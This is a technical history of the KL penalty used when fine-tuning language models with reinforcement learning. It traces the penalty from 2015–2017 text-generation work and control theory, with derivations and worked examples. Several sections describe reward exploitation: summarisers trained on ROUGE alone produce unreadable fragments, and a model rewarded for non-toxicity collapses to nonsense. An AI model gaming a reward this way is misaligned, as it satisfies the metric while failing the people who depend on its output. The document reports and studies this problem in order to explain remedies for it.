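# Origins of the KL penalty for fine-tuning sequence models, from control theory to the first language models trained on human preferences

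## Training text generators on rewards, 2015 to 2017

Researchers subtract a KL penalty from the reward when they train a pretrained language model further by reinforcement learning. The penalty is based on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed copy of the original model. Any change in the model's behaviour therefore has to raise the reward by at least as much as it raises the penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used such a penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), when they trained a language model on human judgments of its writing, and several later projects of that kind kept it.

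A model trained only on a reward can drift into outputs that score well but read badly. This problem is older than the KL penalty. Between 2015 and 2017, several groups met it while training translation models, summarisers and chatbots, and they dealt with it in other ways. In this section, the policy is the model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The prior is the fixed, pretrained model, which researchers now usually call the reference model.

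### Predicting the next token

A sequence model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word, a fragment of a word or a single character. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

$$\pi(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

A translator or summariser works in the same way, except that each probability also depends on an input $x$, the sentence to translate or the article to summarise. The generators of 2015 to 2017 were recurrent neural networks, which carry a vector of numbers from one step to the next as a record of the text so far. The product formula does not depend on this architecture, so it also holds for the larger models that came later.

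Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the network so that human-written text becomes as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising

$$L_{\mathrm{ML}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(w^*_t\mid w^*_1,\dots,w^*_{t-1},x)$$

where the starred tokens come from a human reference. Many papers call this the cross-entropy loss. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave a feel for how much it achieves. On one of their datasets a trained model had a perplexity of 50, which means roughly that it hesitated among 50 words at each step. An untrained model hesitates among the whole vocabulary, about 10,000 words.

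In the same paper, Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory made two objections to maximum likelihood training. The first was that during training the network always sees a correct, human-written beginning, whereas in use it has to continue its own words, and one early mistake can lead to text unlike anything in the training data. They called this exposure bias. The second was that the loss scores one word at a time, while researchers judge the finished text by other measures. For translation the usual measure was BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences in the output also occur in a reference translation and penalizes outputs that are too short. For summaries it was ROUGE, which also counts overlap with a reference; the variant ROUGE-2 counts how many of the reference's two-word sequences appear in the summary. Neither score is differentiable, so ordinary gradient descent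 cannot raise it directly.

### Generation as a series of actions

Reinforcement learning can train a text generator on a score that isn't differentiable, because it needs only the score's value. In each state, an agent chooses an action according to its policy and receives a reward. For text, the state is the input together with the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward, such as a BLEU score, usually comes when the text is complete.

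Policy-gradient methods change the policy's parameters directly. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of the average reward is itself an average over the policy's own samples:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[R(x)]=\sum_x R(x)\,\nabla\pi(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[R(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(x)\big]$$

The simplest algorithm of this type, REINFORCE, samples a text, scores it, and raises the text's log probability in proportion to the score. Implementations usually subtract a baseline from the score, such as the average score, so that texts scoring above the baseline become more likely and texts scoring below it less likely. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average.

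Q-learning instead trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. Training moves each estimate toward the immediate reward plus the best estimate available at the next state, $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimate. One advantage of Q-learning is that it can learn from actions another policy chose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) avoided it because estimates of future reward can differ by orders of magnitude from the outputs of a likelihood-trained network, which makes the pretrained weights a poor starting point, whereas a policy gradient can start from them unchanged.

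Training a text generator on rewards requires a good starting policy. A random policy choosing from 10,000 words will practically never produce a 10-to-30-word sentence worth reinforcing. Ranzato and colleagues tried REINFORCE from a random start and never got it to converge in a reasonable time. These systems therefore first used pretraining to make reward training possible.

BLEU, ROUGE and hand-written scores only approximate what their users want, and a policy trained on them will move toward whatever scores highly, including outputs that the designers of the score would reject. This report calls that outcome reward exploitation. Looking back on this period in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) describe an extreme case. A model rewarded for avoiding toxic language may end up repeating one nonsensical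 sequence, which earns the reward because it is not toxic. The model has then lost the distribution it learned in pretraining. They describe this loss with the machine-learning term catastrophic forgetting.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities describe such a collapse in terms of the policy's probabilities. The first is the policy's entropy, $H(\pi)=-\sum_x\pi(x)\log\pi(x)$, which is zero when the policy always produces the same output and largest when all outputs are equally likely. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and a choice between two equally likely outputs has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

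The KL divergence of a policy $\pi$ from a prior $p$ is the average, over samples from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,p)=\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\log p(x)]-H(\pi)$$

The divergence is zero when the policy and the prior are identical and positive otherwise. As the right-hand form shows, a policy keeps the divergence low by producing text to which the prior assigns high probability and by keeping its own entropy high.

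The order of the arguments matters because a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,p)$ strongly discourages output that is improbable under the prior but only weakly discourages a loss of variety. If a prior gives probability 0.99 to a sensible reply and 0.01 to gibberish, and a policy produces each half of the time, then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,p)=0.5\log(0.5/0.99)+0.5\log(0.5/0.01)\approx1.61$ nats. If instead the prior gives two replies equal probability and the policy produces one of them 99% of the time, the divergence is $0.99\log(0.99/0.5)+0.01\log(0.01/0.5)\approx0.64$ nats. It rises to only 0.69 nats if the policy drops the other reply altogether, but it is infinite if a policy ever produces something to which the prior gives probability zero.

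Maximum likelihood training uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction. Minimising the loss over a large body of text amounts to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\text{data},\pi)$, which averages over human text rather than text sampled from the policy. Several of the systems below used a likelihood loss to keep their models from drifting too far.

### MIXER and its schedule

Ranzato and colleagues called their method MIXER, for Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce. It starts with ordinary maximum-likelihood training. Then, for each training sequence of length $T$, the first $T-\Delta$ tokens keep the likelihood loss and only the last $\Delta$ tokens, usually two or three, train on the reward. After some passes through the data, the boundary moves back by another $\Delta$ tokens, and this repeats until REINFORCE covers the whole sequence. Early in this process, the reward can influence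 only the end of each sentence, so the policy starts exploring from a beginning that a human wrote.

MIXER scored higher than maximum likelihood training on all three tasks. ROUGE-2 for headline-length summaries rose from 13.01 to 16.22, BLEU for German-to-English translation from 17.74 to 20.73, and BLEU for image captions from 27.8 to 29.16. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the reward. The paper also tested a method that mixes the model's own predictions into its training inputs but keeps the likelihood loss and uses no reward. In translation that method reached 20.12, which is most of MIXER's gain. In summarisation it did worse than maximum likelihood, so the reward does seem to have made the difference there.

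MIXER's output stayed fluent because training started from a pretrained model and introduced the reward slowly. By the last stage the likelihood loss is gone, so only the score ties the model to human text, and nothing in the objective ties it to the pretrained model. One result in the paper hints at the risk. When MIXER was trained on ROUGE, its summaries scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of the model trained without a reward, even though the two metrics measure related things. Training on BLEU raised the BLEU score to 9.32 without a similar loss on ROUGE, where the model scored 15.1. All of these metrics are automatic, so they don't show whether readers would have liked the summaries better.

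*Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) reports that MIXER was very sensitive to the form of its annealing schedule and to other settings, including the learning rate. The paper's alternative method estimates the future reward of each partial caption by completing it several times at random, instead of crediting every word with the final score.

### A dialogue reward that contained the pretrained model

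Li and colleagues borrowed MIXER's schedule for a chatbot. Their pretrained model had learned from about 80 million exchanges in film subtitles, and it had two habits that they wanted to remove: it answered almost anything with some version of "I don't know", and two copies of it in conversation soon fell into a loop. No reference text defines a good conversation, so they wrote a reward by hand, $r=0.25\,r_1+0.25\,r_2+0.5\,r_3$. The term $r_1$ is high when the pretrained model would be unlikely to answer the new turn with any of eight dull replies. The term $r_2$ is high when a speaker's consecutive turns differ in meaning, as measured by the network's internal vectors. And $r_3$ is for coherence:

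$$r_3=\frac{1}{N_a}\log p(a\mid q,p')+\frac{1}{N_q}\log p_{\mathrm{back}}(q\mid a)$$

Here $a$ is the new reply, $q$ and $p'$ are the two turns before it, the $N$s are lengths in tokens, and $p$ is the frozen pretrained model. $p_{\mathrm{back}}$ learned to predict $q$ from the reply, so a reply scores well if it fits that turn in particular. Li and colleagues added $r_3$ because a reply could otherwise get a high reward while being ungrammatical or incoherent.

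The first half of $r_3$ is an early log-prior reward, a reward equal (here per token) to the log probability that the pretrained model gives the output. The formula for KL divergence includes this term and also the policy's entropy, which the reward omits. On its own, a log-prior reward would favour the single most probable reply, and the most probable replies in this model were dull, so the rest of the reward had to counteract that preference.

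The policy began as a copy of the pretrained model. It first trained with the coherence score as its only reward, plus a likelihood loss on the opening tokens. As in MIXER, the number of these tokens gradually fell to zero. The policy then trained on the full reward, without the likelihood loss, in simulated conversations of up to five turns between two copies of itself.

Human judges compared the new model with a baseline that also used the coherence score but had no training on simulated conversations. They saw little difference in single replies (the new model won 40% of comparisons and lost 36%), but for whole conversations they preferred the new model in 72% of cases and the baseline in 12%. The average simulated conversation also grew from 3.40 turns to 4.48. This is weaker evidence, because the count stops at a dull reply from a list of eight phrases, which is close to what the reward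 already measured. Some conversations still repeated questions about name and age after a few turns, which $r_2$ missed because it compares only consecutive turns. Li and colleagues wrote that no hand-made reward could cover what makes a conversation good, and that ideally the system would receive its rewards from people.

### Likelihood losses in translation

A more direct way to hold the policy in place is to keep training on human text throughout. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, did this as an option. Their method trains two networks. The critic, which can see the reference translation, estimates the future score $\hat Q$ of each possible next token, and the actor (the policy) shifts probability toward tokens with high estimates. Both start from pretraining. The update to the actor is

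$$\sum_t\sum_a\frac{d\pi(a\mid\hat y_{<t},x)}{d\theta}\,\hat Q(a)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{d}{d\theta}\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

where $\hat y$ is the policy's own sample, $y$ the reference and $\theta$ the parameters of the actor. With $\lambda=0$, initialisation is the only thing that ties the policy to human text. With $\lambda=0.1$, the value in their combined runs, the likelihood gradient stays on during reward training.

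The likelihood gradient was added partly for a technical reason. Without it, the policy tended to become deterministic early, and its gradient vanished because there were no alternatives left to compare. Adding it improved results on two tasks. On a synthetic task, repairing 30-character strings in which 30% of the characters were wrong, the error rate was 18.4% after maximum likelihood training, 17.31% with the actor-critic method and 17.1% with both combined. On German-to-English translation with beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences during decoding, the BLEU scores were 27.56, 27.75 and 28.53 respectively. Training on the reward alone therefore added only 0.19 points with beam search, although it added about 1.5 with word-by-word decoding.

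A team at Google made the mixture a standard part of its objective. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) the model first trains by maximum likelihood until it converges, and then maximises

$$\mathcal{O}_{\mathrm{mixed}}=\alpha\,\mathcal{O}_{\mathrm{ML}}+\mathcal{O}_{\mathrm{RL}},\qquad\alpha=0.017$$

where $\mathcal{O}_{\mathrm{ML}}$ is the log-likelihood of the reference translations and $\mathcal{O}_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the expected value of a variant of BLEU that behaves better on single sentences. The stated purpose of the likelihood term was to stabilise training. Refining the English-to-French model in this way raised its BLEU score from 38.95 to 39.92. For English to German the score slipped from 24.67 to 24.60, even though it had risen by about 0.4 on the data used for tuning.

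The team then had raters fluent in both languages score 500 English-to-French translations from 0 to 6. Reward training raised the BLEU score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16, but the raters' score went from 4.46 to 4.44. Human translations scored 4.82. The team suggested that the sample may have been too small, the BLEU gain too slight for people to notice, or BLEU a poor match for quality. The results don't show which explanation is right. They also don't show reward exploitation in the strong sense, since the translations were not clearly worse. Because of the doubt about its benefit, the team left reward training out of its experiments on Google's much larger production data.

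### ROUGE alone and ROUGE with a likelihood loss

The clearest test of what a likelihood loss does came from summarisation. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model at Salesforce to summarise news articles, then refined one version on ROUGE alone and another on ROUGE together with a likelihood loss. They noted that it is possible to game a metric like ROUGE without making a text more readable, and that a likelihood loss, which is in effect a language model, might keep the summaries natural.

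For each article their method produces two summaries, a sampled one $y^s$ and a greedy one $\hat y$ that takes the most probable token at every step. The greedy summary serves as the baseline:

$$L_{\mathrm{RL}}=\big(r(\hat y)-r(y^s)\big)\sum_t\log\pi(y^s_t\mid y^s_{<t},x)$$

If the sample scores higher than the greedy summary, the bracket is negative, and minimising the loss makes the sample more probable. The combined objective is

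$$L_{\mathrm{mixed}}=\gamma L_{\mathrm{RL}}+(1-\gamma)L_{\mathrm{ML}},\qquad\gamma=0.9984$$

The likelihood loss has a very small weight because $\gamma$ corrects for the large difference in size between the two losses. The value of $\gamma$ is therefore a poor guide to how much each loss influences training. The reward was ROUGE-L, another variant of ROUGE.

Paulus and colleagues obtained the following automatic scores and human ratings on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The ratings are on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged over 100 articles with five raters each.

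| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| ROUGE reward and likelihood | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone gave the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the worst summaries. Readability fell by more than two and a half points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The summaries typically had a string of truncated sentences toward the end. The paper's example, a summary about the racing driver Jenson Button, starts well but then breaks into fragments such as "In 11 races" and finally single words like "In" and "And". It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the readable summary from maximum likelihood scored 41.58. Presumably stray common words match something in the reference often enough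 to raise the score overall. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

The mixed objective gave up some of the ROUGE gain without reducing readability. Its lead over plain maximum likelihood in the readability ratings (7.04 against 6.76) is too small to rely on without error bars, but its lead over the ROUGE-only model is clear. The paper's abstract slightly blurs the distinction between the two models, reporting the ROUGE-only model's ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and, in the next sentence, the mixed model's better human ratings.

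### Did reward training overwrite the pretrained policy?

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) took a different approach, fine-tuning generators of melodies and molecules with a penalty for diverging from a fixed pretrained network. They argued that in MIXER, the actor-critic method and the dialogue model, pretraining only helps reinforcement learning start, and reward training then overwrites the pretrained policy. If the reward is incomplete, nothing in these methods protects the qualities it omits or the diversity of the samples.

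The criticism by Jaques and colleagues accurately describes MIXER's objective, since its last stage uses REINFORCE alone, but nobody had measured how far the policy moved from its starting point. The criticism applies to only some of the actor-critic experiments, because Bahdanau and colleagues kept the likelihood gradient on in their combined runs. Jaques and colleagues mention the pretrained initialisation but not this gradient, which is odd because Bahdanau is an author of both papers. Li and colleagues dropped the likelihood loss before the final stage, but half of their reward came from a coherence term that the pretrained model helped to compute, so the policy would lose reward if it moved away from text that model scored highly.

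The passage does not mention Google's translator or the summariser of Paulus and colleagues, and "overwrite" would be too strong a word for either, since both kept learning from human text until the end of training. But a likelihood loss does not protect the same thing as a KL penalty. It pulls the policy toward the reference texts, so it needs a reference for every training input. It also corresponds to the direction $\mathrm{KL}(\text{data},\pi)$. In the earlier example, where the policy produces gibberish half of the time and the human data contain it 1% of the time, that divergence is 0.64 nats, against 1.61 nats for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\text{data})$. The likelihood loss is not computed on the policy's own samples, so it lowers the probability of a bad sample only by raising that of the references, though this indirect pressure was enough for the news summaries.

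The evidence on diversity is mixed. Bahdanau and colleagues saw their policy become increasingly deterministic, as Jaques and colleagues feared, and the likelihood gradient reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Li and colleagues found more variety after reward training. The ratio of distinct words to total words in their chatbot's replies rose from 0.0062 in the pretrained model to 0.017. But they measured this across replies to different messages, with beam search choosing each reply, so a policy that always gave the same answer to the same message could score just as well.

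## KL control before it reached text, 2006 to 2015

The KL penalty that Jaques and colleagues applied to melodies and molecules came from control theory, the study of how to steer a system, such as a robot arm, at the lowest cost. In the mid-2000s control theorists began to study problems in which the controller pays for changing the way a system behaves by default, and the price is a KL divergence. In terms of rewards, the objective is

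$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,p)$$

where $x$ is a whole output or course of events, $r(x)$ its reward, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Choosing actions to maximise this is called KL control. The prior $p$ in this early work was never a model trained on human data. Depending on the author, it was the motion of an uncontrolled system, the policy from the previous round of training, or a policy that picks actions uniformly at random.

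### Paying to change a system's behaviour

In an ordinary control problem the controller picks from a list of actions, and each action fixes the probabilities of the next state. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), did away with the list. Left alone, his system moves from state $i$ to state $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$. The controller may replace these probabilities with any others, $\pi_{ij}$, as long as moves that were impossible stay impossible. Each step then costs

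$$q(i)+\sum_j\pi_{ij}\log\frac{\pi_{ij}}{p_{ij}}$$

where $q(i)$ is the cost of being in state $i$ and the sum is the KL divergence between controlled and uncontrolled behaviour. Todorov explained the second part as a payment. Before each step, the controller names a price of $\log(\pi_{ij}/p_{ij})$ for every possible next state and then pays the price of whichever state comes up. For a state it has made less likely than before, the price is negative and the controller collects money. The average payment is exactly the KL divergence.

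He chose this cost because it makes the problem easy to solve. Let $v(i)$ be the lowest total cost that the controller can expect from state $i$ onward. In an ordinary problem, $v$ satisfies an equation with a minimum over actions in it, which usually has no neat solution. With the KL cost, the minimum has a closed form, and substituting $z(i)=e^{-v(i)}$ leaves a linear equation:

$$z(i)=e^{-q(i)}\sum_j p_{ij}\,z(j)$$

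A computer can solve this by setting every $z$ to 1 and applying the right-hand side repeatedly.

Todorov never treats the default behaviour in the paper as worth keeping. To find shortest paths through a graph, for example, he used a random walk as the uncontrolled system and then raised the cost of each step until the KL cost was small by comparison. The computed distances were too long with a step cost of 1, but with a step cost of 50 they matched the true distances after rounding.

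### The optimal policy in closed form

The objective $J$ has an exact optimum, and a little algebra is enough to find it. Since $r(x)=\beta\log e^{r(x)/\beta}$, the reward and the penalty fit into a single logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z=\sum_x p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, gives a proper distribution:

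$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Writing $Z\pi^*(x)$ for the denominator and moving the constant out of the sum turns the objective into

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero if $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy and its score is $\beta\log Z$. $\pi^*$ is the tilted distribution, which is the prior with each probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward and then rescaled to sum to 1.

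For two outputs $x$ and $y$, the formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi^*(y)}=\frac{p(x)}{p(y)}\,e^{(r(x)-r(y))/\beta}$$

An extra reward of $\beta$ therefore multiplies an output's odds relative to any other output by $e$, about 2.7. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the distribution unchanged. An output with zero probability under the prior stays at zero, however high its reward.

Suppose there are three possible outputs, and the one with the highest reward is the least likely under the prior.

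| Output | Prior | Reward | $p\,e^{r}$ | Optimum, β = 1 | $p\,e^{r/3}$ | Optimum, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Third | 0.1 | 3 | 2.01 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The prior has an average reward of 0.6. With β = 1, the optimal policy has an average reward of 2.0 and a divergence of 0.77 nats from the prior. With β = 3, its average reward is 0.96 and its divergence is only 0.06 nats. A policy that always produced the third output would get the full reward of 3, but its divergence would be $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats. With β = 1, its score would be 0.70, compared with 1.23 for the optimal policy.

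### From whole outputs to single tokens

Todorov applied the KL penalty at each step. In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009; journal version 2012), Kappen, Gómez and Opper showed that the total penalty over all steps is itself a KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled distributions over entire trajectories. The optimal controlled system is then a tilted distribution over trajectories, and finding the best next move becomes a probabilistic inference problem, for which many approximate methods already existed.

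In one of their examples, a tower of four blocks stood on a ring of four positions and had to be rebuilt two positions away in eight moves. The prior picked a stack at random and moved its top block left, right or not at all. Both ways round the ring were equally long, so the optimal controller moved the first block left or right with equal probability. Ordinary optimal control would not require this randomness, because always choosing the same direction would work equally well.

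A text is also a trajectory, with one step per token. Because the probability of a text is a product of token probabilities, the logarithm of the ratio between policy and prior is a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(w_t\mid w_{<t})}{p(w_t\mid w_{<t})}$$

Here $w_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $w_t$. Averaging both sides over texts sampled from the policy gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(w_t\mid w_{<t})}{p(w_t\mid w_{<t})}\right]$$

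The penalty on whole texts is therefore the expected sum of per-token log ratios. A single log ratio can be negative, such as −0.69 when the policy gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the prior gives it 0.4, but the average over the policy's choices at any point in the text is never below zero.

This form is convenient for policy-gradient training because a trainer can subtract β times the log ratio from the reward at each token and then use REINFORCE as usual. Unlike an ordinary reward, the log ratio depends on the policy's parameters. This adds a term to the gradient, but its average is zero, since $\sum_x\pi(x)\nabla\log\pi(x)=\nabla\sum_x\pi(x)=\nabla 1=0$.

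The choice of one token affects which tokens can follow, so the best policy has to look ahead. Let $s$ be the text so far, $a$ the next token and $s'$ the text with that token added. Let $V(s)$ be the most that a policy can expect from $s$ onward, counting both rewards and penalties, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the same quantity once the next token is known to be $a$. Applying the derivation above to a single step, with $Q$ in place of the reward, gives

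$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s')$$

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a p(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=p(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}$$

This is the soft Bellman recursion. It sets the value of a state to a soft maximum over its actions, whereas Q-learning uses the value of the best action. An action gets more weight in the soft maximum the higher the rewards it leads to and the more likely it is under the prior. As β approaches zero, the soft maximum becomes the ordinary maximum over the actions that the prior allows, and as β grows, it approaches the average value under the prior.

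To apply the recursion to the example, suppose that the second and third outputs begin with the same token, which has prior probability 0.4. After that token, the prior continues to the second output with probability 0.75 and to the third with probability 0.25. With β = 1, the value after the shared token is $\log(0.75e^1+0.25e^3)=1.95$, and the value after the other opening token is 0. The optimal policy therefore opens with the shared token in proportion to $0.4e^{1.95}$ and with the other in proportion to 0.6, which gives probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. After the shared token, it picks the third output 71% of the time. Multiplying the unrounded probabilities gives the third output an overall probability of about 0.59, as in the table.

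For a reward that arrives only at the end of a text, $e^{V(s)/\beta}$ is the expected value of $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ when the prior completes $s$. With β = 1, this is Todorov's $z$ written in terms of rewards, and his equation is linear because it only averages under a fixed prior. Real text has far too many possible completions to compute this average exactly, so a text generator has to learn an approximation.

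Todorov and Kappen's group both assumed that the controller can choose the distribution of the next state freely. In *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference* (2012), Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar objected that physical systems rarely allow this. A robot's motor can shift the average position of an arm, but it cannot remove the random noise in its movement. An earlier version of their work, *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010), also argued that choosing actions at random can widen the spread of outcomes but never narrow it. The tilted distribution may therefore describe behaviour that no policy can produce.

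The simplifying assumption was a weakness in robotics, but the objection does not apply to text generation, because choosing a token completely determines the next state. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), a tutorial that treats these methods as one framework, likewise explains that control and inference are exactly equivalent when each action has a single possible outcome, and only approximately equivalent otherwise.

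### The penalty without its entropy

Rawlik and colleagues imagined an event at each step, which they called success, with probability $e^{-\eta C}$, where $C$ is the cost of the step and $\eta$ corresponds to $1/\beta$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory given success at every step is proportional to its probability under the initial policy times $e^{-\eta\times\text{total cost}}$. This is a tilted distribution, with the initial policy as the Bayesian prior.

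The next step was to find the policy closest to this distribution, again measured by KL divergence. If only deterministic policies are allowed, Rawlik and colleagues proved, the answer is the same as for an ordinary control problem with the cost $C-\frac{1}{\eta}\log p(a\mid s)$. The entropy of the policy has disappeared, because a policy that always takes the same action in a given state has none. In terms of rewards, such a policy maximises the average of

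$$r(x)+\beta\log p(x)$$

which is the task reward plus a log-prior reward.

The result is the same if the policy can be random but the objective omits the entropy. The objective is then the policy's average score, which cannot exceed the highest score of any output, so an optimal policy always produces an output with the highest score. In the three-output example with β = 1, the scores are −0.51, −0.20 and 0.70, so the policy always produces the third output. With β = 3, the scores are −1.53, −2.61 and −3.91, so the policy always produces the first output, which is also the prior's most likely output.

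The switch comes at a β of about 1.67, and the second output is not the best at any β. With the full penalty, raising β from 1 to 3 gradually moves probability from the third output to the other two, and all three keep a substantial share. Tuning β therefore cannot make up for the missing entropy, because it only changes which single output gets all the probability. In practice, a policy that starts as a copy of the prior approaches the optimum gradually, so a short training run may preserve some variety even though the objective does not encourage it.

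### Penalties toward the previous policy

Allowing random policies makes the minimisation easy again, since the answer is a tilted distribution or its step-by-step equivalent. But for someone who only wants the lowest cost, that answer is not optimal, because it leaves some probability on inferior actions. Rawlik and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation, each time using the latest policy as the new prior. For a single choice among outputs, this means

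$$\pi_{n+1}(x)\propto\pi_n(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad\pi_n(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{n\,r(x)/\beta}$$

where $p$ is the policy before the first round. After $n$ rounds the policy is the same as after one round with a penalty $n$ times weaker.

In the three-output example with β = 3, the first round gives the outputs probabilities of 0.46, 0.32 and 0.21. The third round gives 0.18, 0.24 and 0.59, which is the optimum for β = 1. After ten rounds, the third output has a probability of 0.996. No round moves the policy by more than 0.09 nats, but by the tenth it is 2.27 nats from where it started, close to the 2.30 nats of a policy that always gives the third output.

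Rawlik and colleagues proved that, for control problems with a fixed number of steps, the expected cost falls to its minimum if the initial policy gives every action nonzero probability. Their bound on the average cost over $N$ rounds includes the divergence from the initial policy divided by $N$, so the initial policy has less influence as training continues.

They turned this scheme into a learning algorithm, Ψ-learning (after the Greek letter psi). It stores a number $\Psi(s,a)$ for each state and action, and the policy is $e^{\Psi(s,a)-\bar\Psi(s)}$, where $\bar\Psi(s)=\log\sum_a e^{\Psi(s,a)}$. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, measured in units of β, the update is

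$$\Psi(s,a)\leftarrow\Psi(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\bar\Psi(s')-\bar\Psi(s)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards. For the best actions, Ψ settles at the same value as the estimate in Q-learning. For all other actions it falls toward minus infinity, which means that their probability falls toward zero. The algorithm has no separate record of the original policy to hold it back. Mohammad Azar, Vicenç Gómez and Bert Kappen arrived at the same update independently and called it dynamic policy programming.

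Other researchers limited the size of each update with a hard bound. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, were concerned that a policy trained on a few observed trials would abandon useful behaviour too quickly. It might, for example, avoid a state forever because it had tried only bad actions there. Their method finds the highest expected reward subject to

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi,q)\le\varepsilon$$

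where $q$ is the observed distribution of states and actions and $p_\pi$ the one that the new policy would produce. When the data come from the last policy, the solution is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\delta(s,a)/\eta}$$

$\delta(s,a)$ measures how much better an action is than the current estimate for its state. $\eta$ takes the place of β, and the algorithm computes it from the bound, so nobody has to choose it. The formula has the same tilted form as before, but $\pi_{\text{old}}$ changes at every update.

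Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, also bounds the average KL divergence between successive policies, but measures it in the opposite direction, from the old policy to the new one. Both methods limit the size of each update but not the total distance from the first policy. A text generator trained under such a bound could gradually move toward gibberish if gibberish scored well. A penalty with constant β for divergence from a fixed prior would depend on the total distance from that prior.

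The starting policy can still affect the result in a method with no fixed prior. Peters and colleagues tested theirs on simulated robot table tennis, where the policy had to choose among prepared strokes. From an initial success rate of about 24%, it could get stuck at about 39%, while a better initial policy led to rates of up to 59%. Initialisation therefore matters for exploration, but that is separate from whether training keeps the initial policy's good qualities once it has found something that scores higher.

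### G-learning and the uniform prior

*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) again used a fixed prior, to correct a fault in Q-learning. Q-learning values a state by the highest estimated value among its actions. If the estimates are noisy, the action with the highest estimate is often just the one with the largest positive error. Suppose that two actions are both worth 0, and that each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +0.5 on average, so Q-learning overvalues the state. Further updates then spread the error to earlier states.

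G-learning replaces the maximum with the soft maximum from the recursion above:

$$G(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,G(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\beta\log\sum_{a'}p(a'\mid s')\,e^{G(s',a')/\beta}\Big]$$

Fox and colleagues wrote this in terms of costs, and their β is the inverse of the one used here. They began with a strong penalty, while the estimates were poor, and reduced its weight in inverse proportion to the number of updates. In the limit, the penalty disappears and G-learning becomes ordinary Q-learning. The penalty therefore could not preserve the prior's behavior in the final policy, even though the prior was fixed.

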